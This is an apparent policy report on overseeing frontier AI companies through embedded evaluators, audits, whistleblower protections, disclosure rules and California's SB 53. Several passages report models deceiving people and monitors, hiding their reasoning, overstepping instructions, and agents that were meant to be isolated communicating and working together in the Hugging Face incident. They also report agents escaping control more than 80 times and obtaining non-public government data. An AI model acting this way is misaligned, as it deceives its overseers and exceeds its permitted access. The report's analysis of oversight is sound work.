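Anthropic announced its arrangement with the outside evaluator METR on October 15. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

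Only METR has access of this kind. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

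OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI behavior; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

| Evaluator | Company | Main task | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
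| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Four months; can speak freely only with pre-approved staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
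| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Embedded evaluations could produce valuable findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will study OpenAI's models during training, testing and internal use. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

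Apollo also agreed, unusually, not to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps office rumors out of a published report, but when an employee contradicts the company, the public may not hear about it unless the company confirms what the employee said.

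The pilots fall far short of what Altman promised. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule will discourage the employees with the most to say. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

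Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the criticism. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four organizations good choices but sees a larger omission in that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. ARI said California had no way to verify this, and Amodei put it first among an embedded evaluator's duties.

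Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to the conditions in the letter, but it covers only one evaluator and excludes model architecture. The agreement's value will depend on how the company interprets "narrowly defined" redactions, and the company made extensive redactions to METR's November assessment.

### Would a yearly audit be better?

An auditor visits a company at set times and compares its conduct with a standard. Illinois will require large developers to hire one every year from 2028. An embedded evaluator stays at the company, so it can follow problems as they develop and ask about things that no audit plan mentions.

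The review of the Hugging Face incident shows how much time matters. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They had noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had left after two days, they would have written their report without the more complete set.

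A simple formula shows why complete records matter. If an assessor reads a random share s of the records, and m records reveal a problem, then approximately

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − s)^m

If 5 records out of 1,000 reveal the problem, an assessor who reads 200 has a 67% chance of finding at least one of them, and an assessor who reads 500 has a 97% chance. These figures assume the records are chosen at random. If the company chooses them, the chance could be zero.

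Reading everything is also hard. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Neither approach can make a weak test informative. Alex Mallen, also of Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the settings where a model was tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). So an auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests correctly without showing that the model is safe.

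**Independence.** People who share an office with a company's staff for months may come to see things as the staff do, and may hope to work there. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the employment check in the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It adds that no such standard can remove the pressure of wanting to be invited back. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract feels that pressure too.

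Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces the people and donors who connect evaluators, AI companies and charities concerned with AI risk. For example, the head of one evaluator, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the evaluations clearly captured. A connection is not evidence that anyone softened a finding, and METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's reasoning. Still, the gaps he identifies would be easy to close, and OpenAI's protocols already provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

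Embedding outside evaluators in companies takes a lot of labor and adds security risk. A team of six embedded all year supplies roughly 280 person-weeks of labor, compared with 24 for a team of six that visits for four weeks. Three embedded teams of that size at each of five developers would require 90 qualified people. Each outsider with deep access also gives thieves another possible way in. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

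Donors fund METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic pays its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, which seems to conflict with the open letter's rule against other significant business. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire turned it down, but it is awkward to assess a possible buyer impartially.

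Company auditing shows the danger of such ties. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from it, and both firms collapsed after the fraud came out. Donations avoid that problem, but Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. It published a proposal for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to start a common fund for assessments that frontier companies would pay into. Evaluators would no longer depend on fees from the companies they were examining, though they would still depend on the industry. A government levy, with a public body assigning evaluators to companies, would make evaluators more independent of the industry.

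When an evaluator tests a model over the internet, the developer can see the questions and could later train on them. If the developer hands over the model's weights instead, someone might steal them. A new type of audit may solve both problems. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a "double-blind" pilot in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini with prompts that Google could not see. Hardware checks kept each side's secrets from the other, although the evaluators still had to trust Google for parts of the process. Such audits could make published scores more credible, but they would not show whether staff follow the company's safety framework.

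An embedded evaluator is the better choice for checking whether a company's statements are true, if the company cannot choose which records the evaluator sees or dismiss the evaluator. A yearly audit is cheaper and easier to write into law, and it gives a legislature a fixed standard to enforce. The two would work well together, since an embedded evaluator could identify problems for the next audit to examine.

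### Employees as a check

Employees can check a company's claims without an access agreement because they know which tests the company skipped and which warnings managers ignored. But they can lose their jobs for telling anyone.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them much, because those laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct and no law covered many of the dangers that worried them. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

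OpenAI's old exit agreement, which Kokotajlo had refused to sign, explains the first request. It barred departing employees from criticizing the company or revealing that the agreement existed, so outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed.

The law has improved since then. SB 53 protects safety staff even if nobody has broken the law, but it covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not conversations with journalists. Federal law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. This has covered Anthropic's staff since the company went public in November, but a report that a model is dangerous is not necessarily a report of fraud.

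Conduct matters as much as written policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Meta reasonable scores for its whistleblowing policy but concluded that the company had undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing other dissent. At OpenAI, three safety researchers closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report recently lost their jobs. The company's apparent reason was that they had shared information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Outsiders cannot judge whether that was fair, but the researchers' colleagues who now have to talk to embedded assessors will probably be more careful.

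Some employees still speak under their own names. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, staff from several companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could help the world pace AI development. Such letters show what the signatories believe, but they contain almost nothing about what happened in a particular test, because that information is usually confidential.

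### The Axios report and the limits of anonymous testimony

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarizes an account that Axios published in late November 2026, based on more than two dozen sources. According to the account, staff at the two companies warned that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. The sources said models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. In some tests, staff had found the systems difficult or impossible to control. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models, and some feared that their leaders would put profits before safety.

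OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither company denies the central claims in its quoted reply, but that does not confirm them.

Testimony from this many people can establish that serious concern at both companies extends beyond one unhappy employee. It can also help investigators decide where to look. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. A congressional committee could ask them which models they meant and request the test records.

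The same testimony cannot show how often the behavior occurs. A model that misled its monitors once, in a test designed to provoke deception, is much less alarming than one that does so every day in ordinary work, and both would fit the published description. Readers also do not know how many of the sources saw an incident themselves. If ten people heard about the same test at the same meeting, their accounts amount to one piece of evidence about what happened in the test. Worried employees also have more reason to call a reporter than their colleagues do, so two dozen sources are weak evidence of the average opinion among thousands of employees.

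Other evidence makes the general claim in the Axios account more believable. METR had found in the spring that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions when they faced hard tasks. But it knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. Only someone with the records can tell whether the newest models are much worse than those METR studied.

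### A checklist for judging an outside assessment

A reader who comes across a new assessment can learn a lot from its terms before reading any of its findings.

1. **Access.** Could the assessor use the company's best internal model, read complete records and speak privately with any employee? Check who chose the material. A long list of documents is less reassuring if the company selected them all.

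2. **The right to publish.** Could the company block or delay the report? One good sign is a published verdict that the company would not have wanted, such as METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make and did not withdraw the criticism. METR published the original review too, so readers could see what had changed.

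3. **Redaction rules.** Did the assessor see the material that the public cannot, and may it say when a missing passage matters? In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR had the full text and judged both the scope of the redactions and the reasons Anthropic gave for them. A note that merely says "redacted for security" gives readers much less to go on.

4. **Funding.** Who paid for the work, and does the assessor have other business with the company or hope to? Free use of models and computing credits counts as support, even when no money changes hands. Look for staff who recently worked at the company, or may soon.

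5. **The right to return.** Can the assessor come back to see whether the company fixed the problems, even if the first report was unwelcome? At present the answers are mostly intentions. METR "tentatively" planned to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026. OpenAI and Transluce, which described its first visit in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, hope to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027, but OpenAI could still decide against it.

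## Deciding who gets which information, and what stays secret

An evaluator inside an AI company will see some things that it should never publish, such as a working method for breaking into a bank's computers, and others that the company would simply prefer to hide. A disclosure rule has to separate the two, and it can require companies to share information with some people but not others. Kolt and colleagues want developers to report safety-critical information to people in government, industry and civil society, and these groups need different amounts of detail. METR argued in January 2025 that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. It wanted developers to disclose their policies and any dangerous capabilities, but not everything about their models.

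The table shows one reasonable way to divide the information. "Licensed auditor" here means an outside assessor whom a government has approved and who would lose the license for leaking.

| Information | Public | Government | Licensed auditors | Rival developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a capability | Yes, after a short check | Immediately | Immediately | Same notice as the public |
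| Test results | Scores, test conditions and known weaknesses | Full results | Full results and raw records | Public version |
| Training methods | General description | Where officials need them to judge a risk | Yes, in confidence | No |
| Model weights | No | Supervised use, no copy | Supervised use, no copy | No |
| Misuse details | That a problem exists and how serious it is | Full details, for officials who can act on them | Full details, for those with the right expertise | Enough to fix the same flaw |

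Weights are the easiest case for secrecy, because anyone who copies them can run the model and strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Some developers choose to publish weights, but a disclosure rule doesn't need to require it. The table includes rival developers because one attack may work on several companies' models, and a company can't defend against an attack it doesn't know about.

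A good reason for secrecy often justifies withholding only part of a finding, or withholding it only for a while. Suppose Northlake's testers find that Heron, the company's fictional model, breaks into well-protected software in a third of its attempts. Northlake could announce this within days. It would send details of the flaws only to the people who maintain the software, and the full test records to the government and the auditors. Only the auditors would see how Northlake trained the model. Northlake could publish the details of the flaws once the maintainers had fixed them.

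### Trade secrets and California's training-data law

Companies most often object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. That objection has reached the courts over AB 2013, a California law separate from SB 53. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public to post a "high-level summary" of the training data. Mondaq lists 12 required topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information. The law applies to systems released since January 2022 and covers many companies far behind the frontier.

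Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 over California's law requiring disclosure of generative AI training data. Its motion said the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it develops its models, as quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. Developers spend heavily on choosing and cleaning data, and a rival that knew their methods could skip some of the experiments. xAI also relied on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A trade secret can legally count as property, and publishing it destroys its value. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* adds that developers who released systems before the law existed had no warning that they would have to disclose anything.

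On March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he accepted that details about datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too abstractly. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without going to court, which weakened xAI's position.

Those summaries reveal very little, however. Both companies listed broad categories, such as public internet material, data from partners, data from users and synthetic data, without naming a specific dataset. Anthropic added that it uses a general-purpose web crawler. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok trained on one of their drawings. A summary might give the illustrator a source and a collection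 period to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

OpenAI and Anthropic complied with AB 2013 without giving details, so the law has not shown that detailed disclosure is harmless. Auditors could learn more from a developer's training data. For example, an auditor could compare it with a public test and publish the percentage of the test's questions that appear in it. Readers would then know how far to trust the model's score on that test, without the developer having to reveal its data sources to rivals.

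### Can a government make a company speak?

xAI also argued that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, which limits a government's power to compel speech as well as its power to silence people. Courts give commercial speech less protection than political speech, and they have two main tests for it. Under the easier one, a state may require purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. Under the stricter one, the law must directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary.

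The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of Bernal's reasoning. He applied the stricter test and still thought xAI had not shown it would probably win. For instance, a customer might reasonably want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. xAI complained that California was trying to influence its models' political views, but Bernal found nothing in the law's text to support that.

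He did see a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end. Evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the state had asked for more than it needed. Vaguer summaries better protect trade secrets, but they make it harder for California to argue that the law informs anyone.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judges seemed skeptical of its case at a hearing on November 18, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. As of November 28, the court had not ruled. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, supported the law in a brief that it describes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argued that courts should be more lenient toward laws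 that increase the flow of accurate information about products, because people need this information both as consumers and as citizens.

In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) calls the law modest but thinks the case is worth following for its constitutional arguments. Some of those arguments could be stronger against a safety rule. Bernal's reasoning depends on customers choosing between products, and a model that only its developer's staff can use has no customers. To require a public report on such a model, a state would probably have to rely on another interest, such as preventing catastrophes. A law is also easier to defend if it makes a company publish facts, such as a test score or the date of an incident, than if it makes the company give an opinion, such as that its own model is dangerous.

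### Would disclosure help rivals go faster?

Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment raise a different problem, since disclosure could increase the danger it was supposed to reveal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He said Anthropic hid exactly what was speeding up its research because the information was commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and said Anthropic was still weighing it.

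The safety reason is serious. If METR had explained how to double the speed of AI research, competitors could have begun copying the method that week, and no later rule could have undone the disclosure. But this is mainly a reason to hide methods, and Anthropic also cut material that METR needed to explain its detailed estimates. The analysis of possible bottlenecks is a harder case, because it would have helped the public judge whether progress was likely to continue but might also have shown rivals where to invest.

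Anthropic benefits commercially whether it redacts for safety or commercial reasons, so someone else should check which reason applies to each passage. METR (2025) did this for an earlier document, a pilot risk report by Anthropic. It read the full version, found the redactions "justified on balance" by the reasons the company had stated publicly, and confirmed that the public version marked them accurately. A law could go further and require the company to label each redaction as commercial or safety-related. The commercial redactions could then expire after about a year, when most of the methods would be out of date.

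Such a check matters because the redacted evidence may bear on Anthropic's own promises. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against that policy. If that analysis disagrees with Cotra's view, outsiders will find it hard to judge which is right without the redacted evidence.

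The same argument about rivals applies to China, where American safety rules might also not bind a competitor. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese spies would find out anyway. That is more convincing for the news that a capability exists than for the details of a method, which spies may miss or learn late. Keeping a method secret can therefore still preserve a lead.

### What OpenAI revealed about its pretraining

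In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining progress from GPT-3.5 onward in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. AI companies usually guard such figures closely as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so the disclosure is a useful test of how much a company can reveal.

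Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which is the same as the model's average loss:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower L is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, e^(−L) is the typical probability (the geometric mean) the model gave to the correct token.

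| Model or range | L | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects more transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent. He wants companies to agree on a limit, defined by perplexity and other metrics, that nobody will cross until people can monitor AI behavior better. He attributed a steep acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation, though AI had already made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

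OpenAI told the public how fast its pretraining was improving, and roughly why, without publishing its training recipe. Microsoft soon reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz calls on Anthropic and Google to follow. He also quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who says he has no inside information but suspects that METR's unredacted report contains similar figures for Anthropic. Calvin argues that such figures can't be very sensitive commercially if OpenAI was willing to publish them.

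That argument is a good one for the figures, but not for the methods behind them. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may also have a legal reason for its silence. The company is in a "quiet period" until December 14 after selling shares to the public, and if it published an important number now, investors might ask why the prospectus left it out. If he is right, a law meant to give investors reliable information could delay information about safety. A clear legal duty to publish the figures might help, because the company would no longer choose when to release them.

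The disclosure still leaves a lot out. OpenAI measured its models on a private collection of its own code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The score also misses improvements made after pretraining. By this measure GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, because nearly all the progress between them came from post-training and reasoning. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so a software maintainer who read that a model had reached 0.76 would not know whether to expect new attacks.

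Comparing companies is difficult too, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 400-byte file equally well, with a total loss of 200 bits. One company's system splits the file into 100 tokens, for a loss of 2 bits per token. The other splits it into 160, for a loss of 1.25 bits per token, so its model looks much better. Dividing by bytes instead gives 0.5 bits per byte for both. Microsoft avoided the problem because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other companies might have to report bits per byte. A disclosure rule could require that measure, calculated on a common test set that no developer had trained on.

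### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organization, would make far more information public. Its Plan A, published in July 2026, proposes that the United States and China regulate frontier AI together, so that neither has to cut corners for fear of the other. The plan relies on "total research transparency", which Cotra (2026) describes in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Everyone could see almost anything that an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments as a company's researchers. Model weights would stay secret even from the researchers, and customer data would stay private.

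This would certainly leak valuable methods. The AI Futures Project roughly guesses that 67% of progress in algorithms would reach secret projects. But it thinks about 47% would leak even if research took place inside secured data centers and the public saw only redacted reports, because researchers would still know the ideas when they went home. Keeping the researchers inside as well might reduce the figure to 14%. If these guesses are about right, ordinary secrecy protects much less than companies suppose. The Project admits that its staff are not security experts.

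Plan A also addresses McCandlish's worry about a roadmap. If every developer could see every new method immediately, none would gain a lasting lead by discovering one, so they would have less reason to race. That works only if all the leading developers take part. A single company that opened its research would lose its advantage while its rivals kept theirs, so Plan A does not show that Anthropic should have published METR's evidence unilaterally. Total openness could also discourage companies from studying their models' bad behavior, since they could not hide embarrassing results.

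Cotra's case for the idea comes from her work on METR's four-company Frontier Risk Report. Each question METR sent the companies needed an obvious connection to misaligned AI, so METR had to decide what argument it wanted to make about risk before it wrote the questionnaire. For example, it asked whether any model reasoned in "neuralese", an internal code that people can't read, and all four companies said no. But it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even though the answer might have revealed a problem that nobody had thought of.

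The answers passed through lawyers and communications staff, so METR received official statements rather than a researcher's frank account. Redaction affected the quality of METR's thinking as well as what the public could read. For months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all the information. When the group could talk to more of its peers, they raised many points that it had not considered.

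Cotra also expects openness to make rules easier to enforce. Researchers at competing companies have the expertise to spot violations and a reason to report them, and they could do both as the violations happened. A company would find it much harder to train a "secret loyalty" into a model that governments or armies might later depend on.

She still thinks the plan is unlikely to happen. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up very valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system built on outside auditing, which METR is trying to develop.

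Such a system could solve part of her problem, because an embedded evaluator who can read any record does not need to justify each question in advance. But six people in an office cannot replace the wider discussion that improved METR's thinking. Companies could let evaluators consult a larger group of outside experts, bound by confidentiality, before the redactions are final. That would put more secrets at risk, but far fewer than Plan A would.

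### Telling a government is not telling the public

Officials are the obvious people to trust with sensitive information, and most of the reports required by the new laws go to them. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

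By early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). One reason to hide some of it is that developers could train their models to pass tests they had seen in advance. But officials could publish which models they examined, what kinds of danger they looked for and what they decided. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the government held back a model because it was dangerous or because its developer had fallen out of favor.

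Governments also want to use powerful models and stay ahead of other countries, so they may not pass on a warning that would slow development. Ball and Kokotajlo feared that only a company's staff and a few people at the top of government would know about a world-changing system. Requiring disclosure only to officials does not prevent that.

New York will begin receiving reports in January. Its incident reports, like California's, are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A new research center at Binghamton University will help the state review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so people outside the regulator will at least examine the frameworks.

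Other states might learn of incidents through New York. Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have (*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). New York is well placed to try this because its AI office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

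Narayan's example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate and worked together. The next target could be anywhere, and most states have no law requiring developers to report incidents to them. Sharing reports could also help states that have such a law. New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, so California might learn of an incident up to 12 days sooner if New York shared its reports.

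Every state that joined would be another place where secrets could leak. Each would also need to protect the reports under its own public records law, or a journalist could obtain in one state what another had refused to release. Even if all 50 states took part, their residents would learn nothing unless officials also published some details, such as the date, type and severity of each incident.

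## Enforcing the rules and judging whether they work

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws with a record to judge, because New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. The public part of that record includes the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet the law's requirements, and Anthropic's own compliance framework. Both companies have also kept publishing system cards, which can serve as the transparency reports the law requires.

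The rest is confidential. Developers file incident reports and summaries of internal risks with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), through a portal described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The public can also report incidents there. The page gives no counts, and the office's first yearly report is not due until January, so outsiders do not know how many incident reports the office has received.

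Legislators may not learn much more, because the incident reports that they and the governor can receive may have information removed, CalMatters (2025) reported. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets, public safety and security before passing reports on. SB 53 was supposed to give legislators evidence for future laws, and heavy redaction would defeat that purpose.

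California said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Late amendments to the bill had limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and had cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, says Newsom should have signed the earlier, broader SB 1047 instead of vetoing it. OpenAI also wants a stronger law, and in August it asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break through another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

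California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December. The maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer ($500 million in revenue). The European Union can fine a company up to 3% of its annual revenue.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks, so failing to do so can now be illegal.

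OpenAI and the Midas Project agree that this was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its system card that it had no definitive evidence the model reached that threshold. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

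OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The system card stated that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. So the dispute is between two rules:

- Midas Project: high cyber capability → safeguards
- OpenAI: high cyber capability + long-range autonomy → safeguards

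OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in the model. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

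The Midas Project has the better argument, mainly because OpenAI treated uncertainty inconsistently. It was unsure about both the model's hacking ability and its autonomy, but assumed that the model had the first and lacked the second. OpenAI also explained its reading of the text only in the document that accompanied the release, when the other reading would have meant adding safeguards or waiting. Still, a court might accept that the text was unclear, and nobody has shown that the missing safeguards led to harm.

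No public ruling or penalty has followed. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. That leaves open who decides what a framework means when the company that wrote it calls it ambiguous. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a disclosure law could apply the same rule to safety frameworks. The law could also require a company to publish any new interpretation before releasing the model it affects.

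### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, which is easier to check. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will rate each new model from tier one to tier three on cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such ratings in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

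OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its safety work and said the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face incident had just brought to public attention.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. But SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, so an unpublished rating might not be enough. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted one violation for each release, or $12 million if it counted each of the 12 missing ratings.

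The larger problem is that a company can write one framework to comply with the law and use another to make its decisions. Outsiders can then hold the company only to the first, which matters less.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, but he used older laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes claims for unfair competition, which covers misleading statements to the public, and for public nuisance.

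According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that SB 53's confidential reports had not given the public. Not all of these incidents were attacks on outsiders. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face hack.

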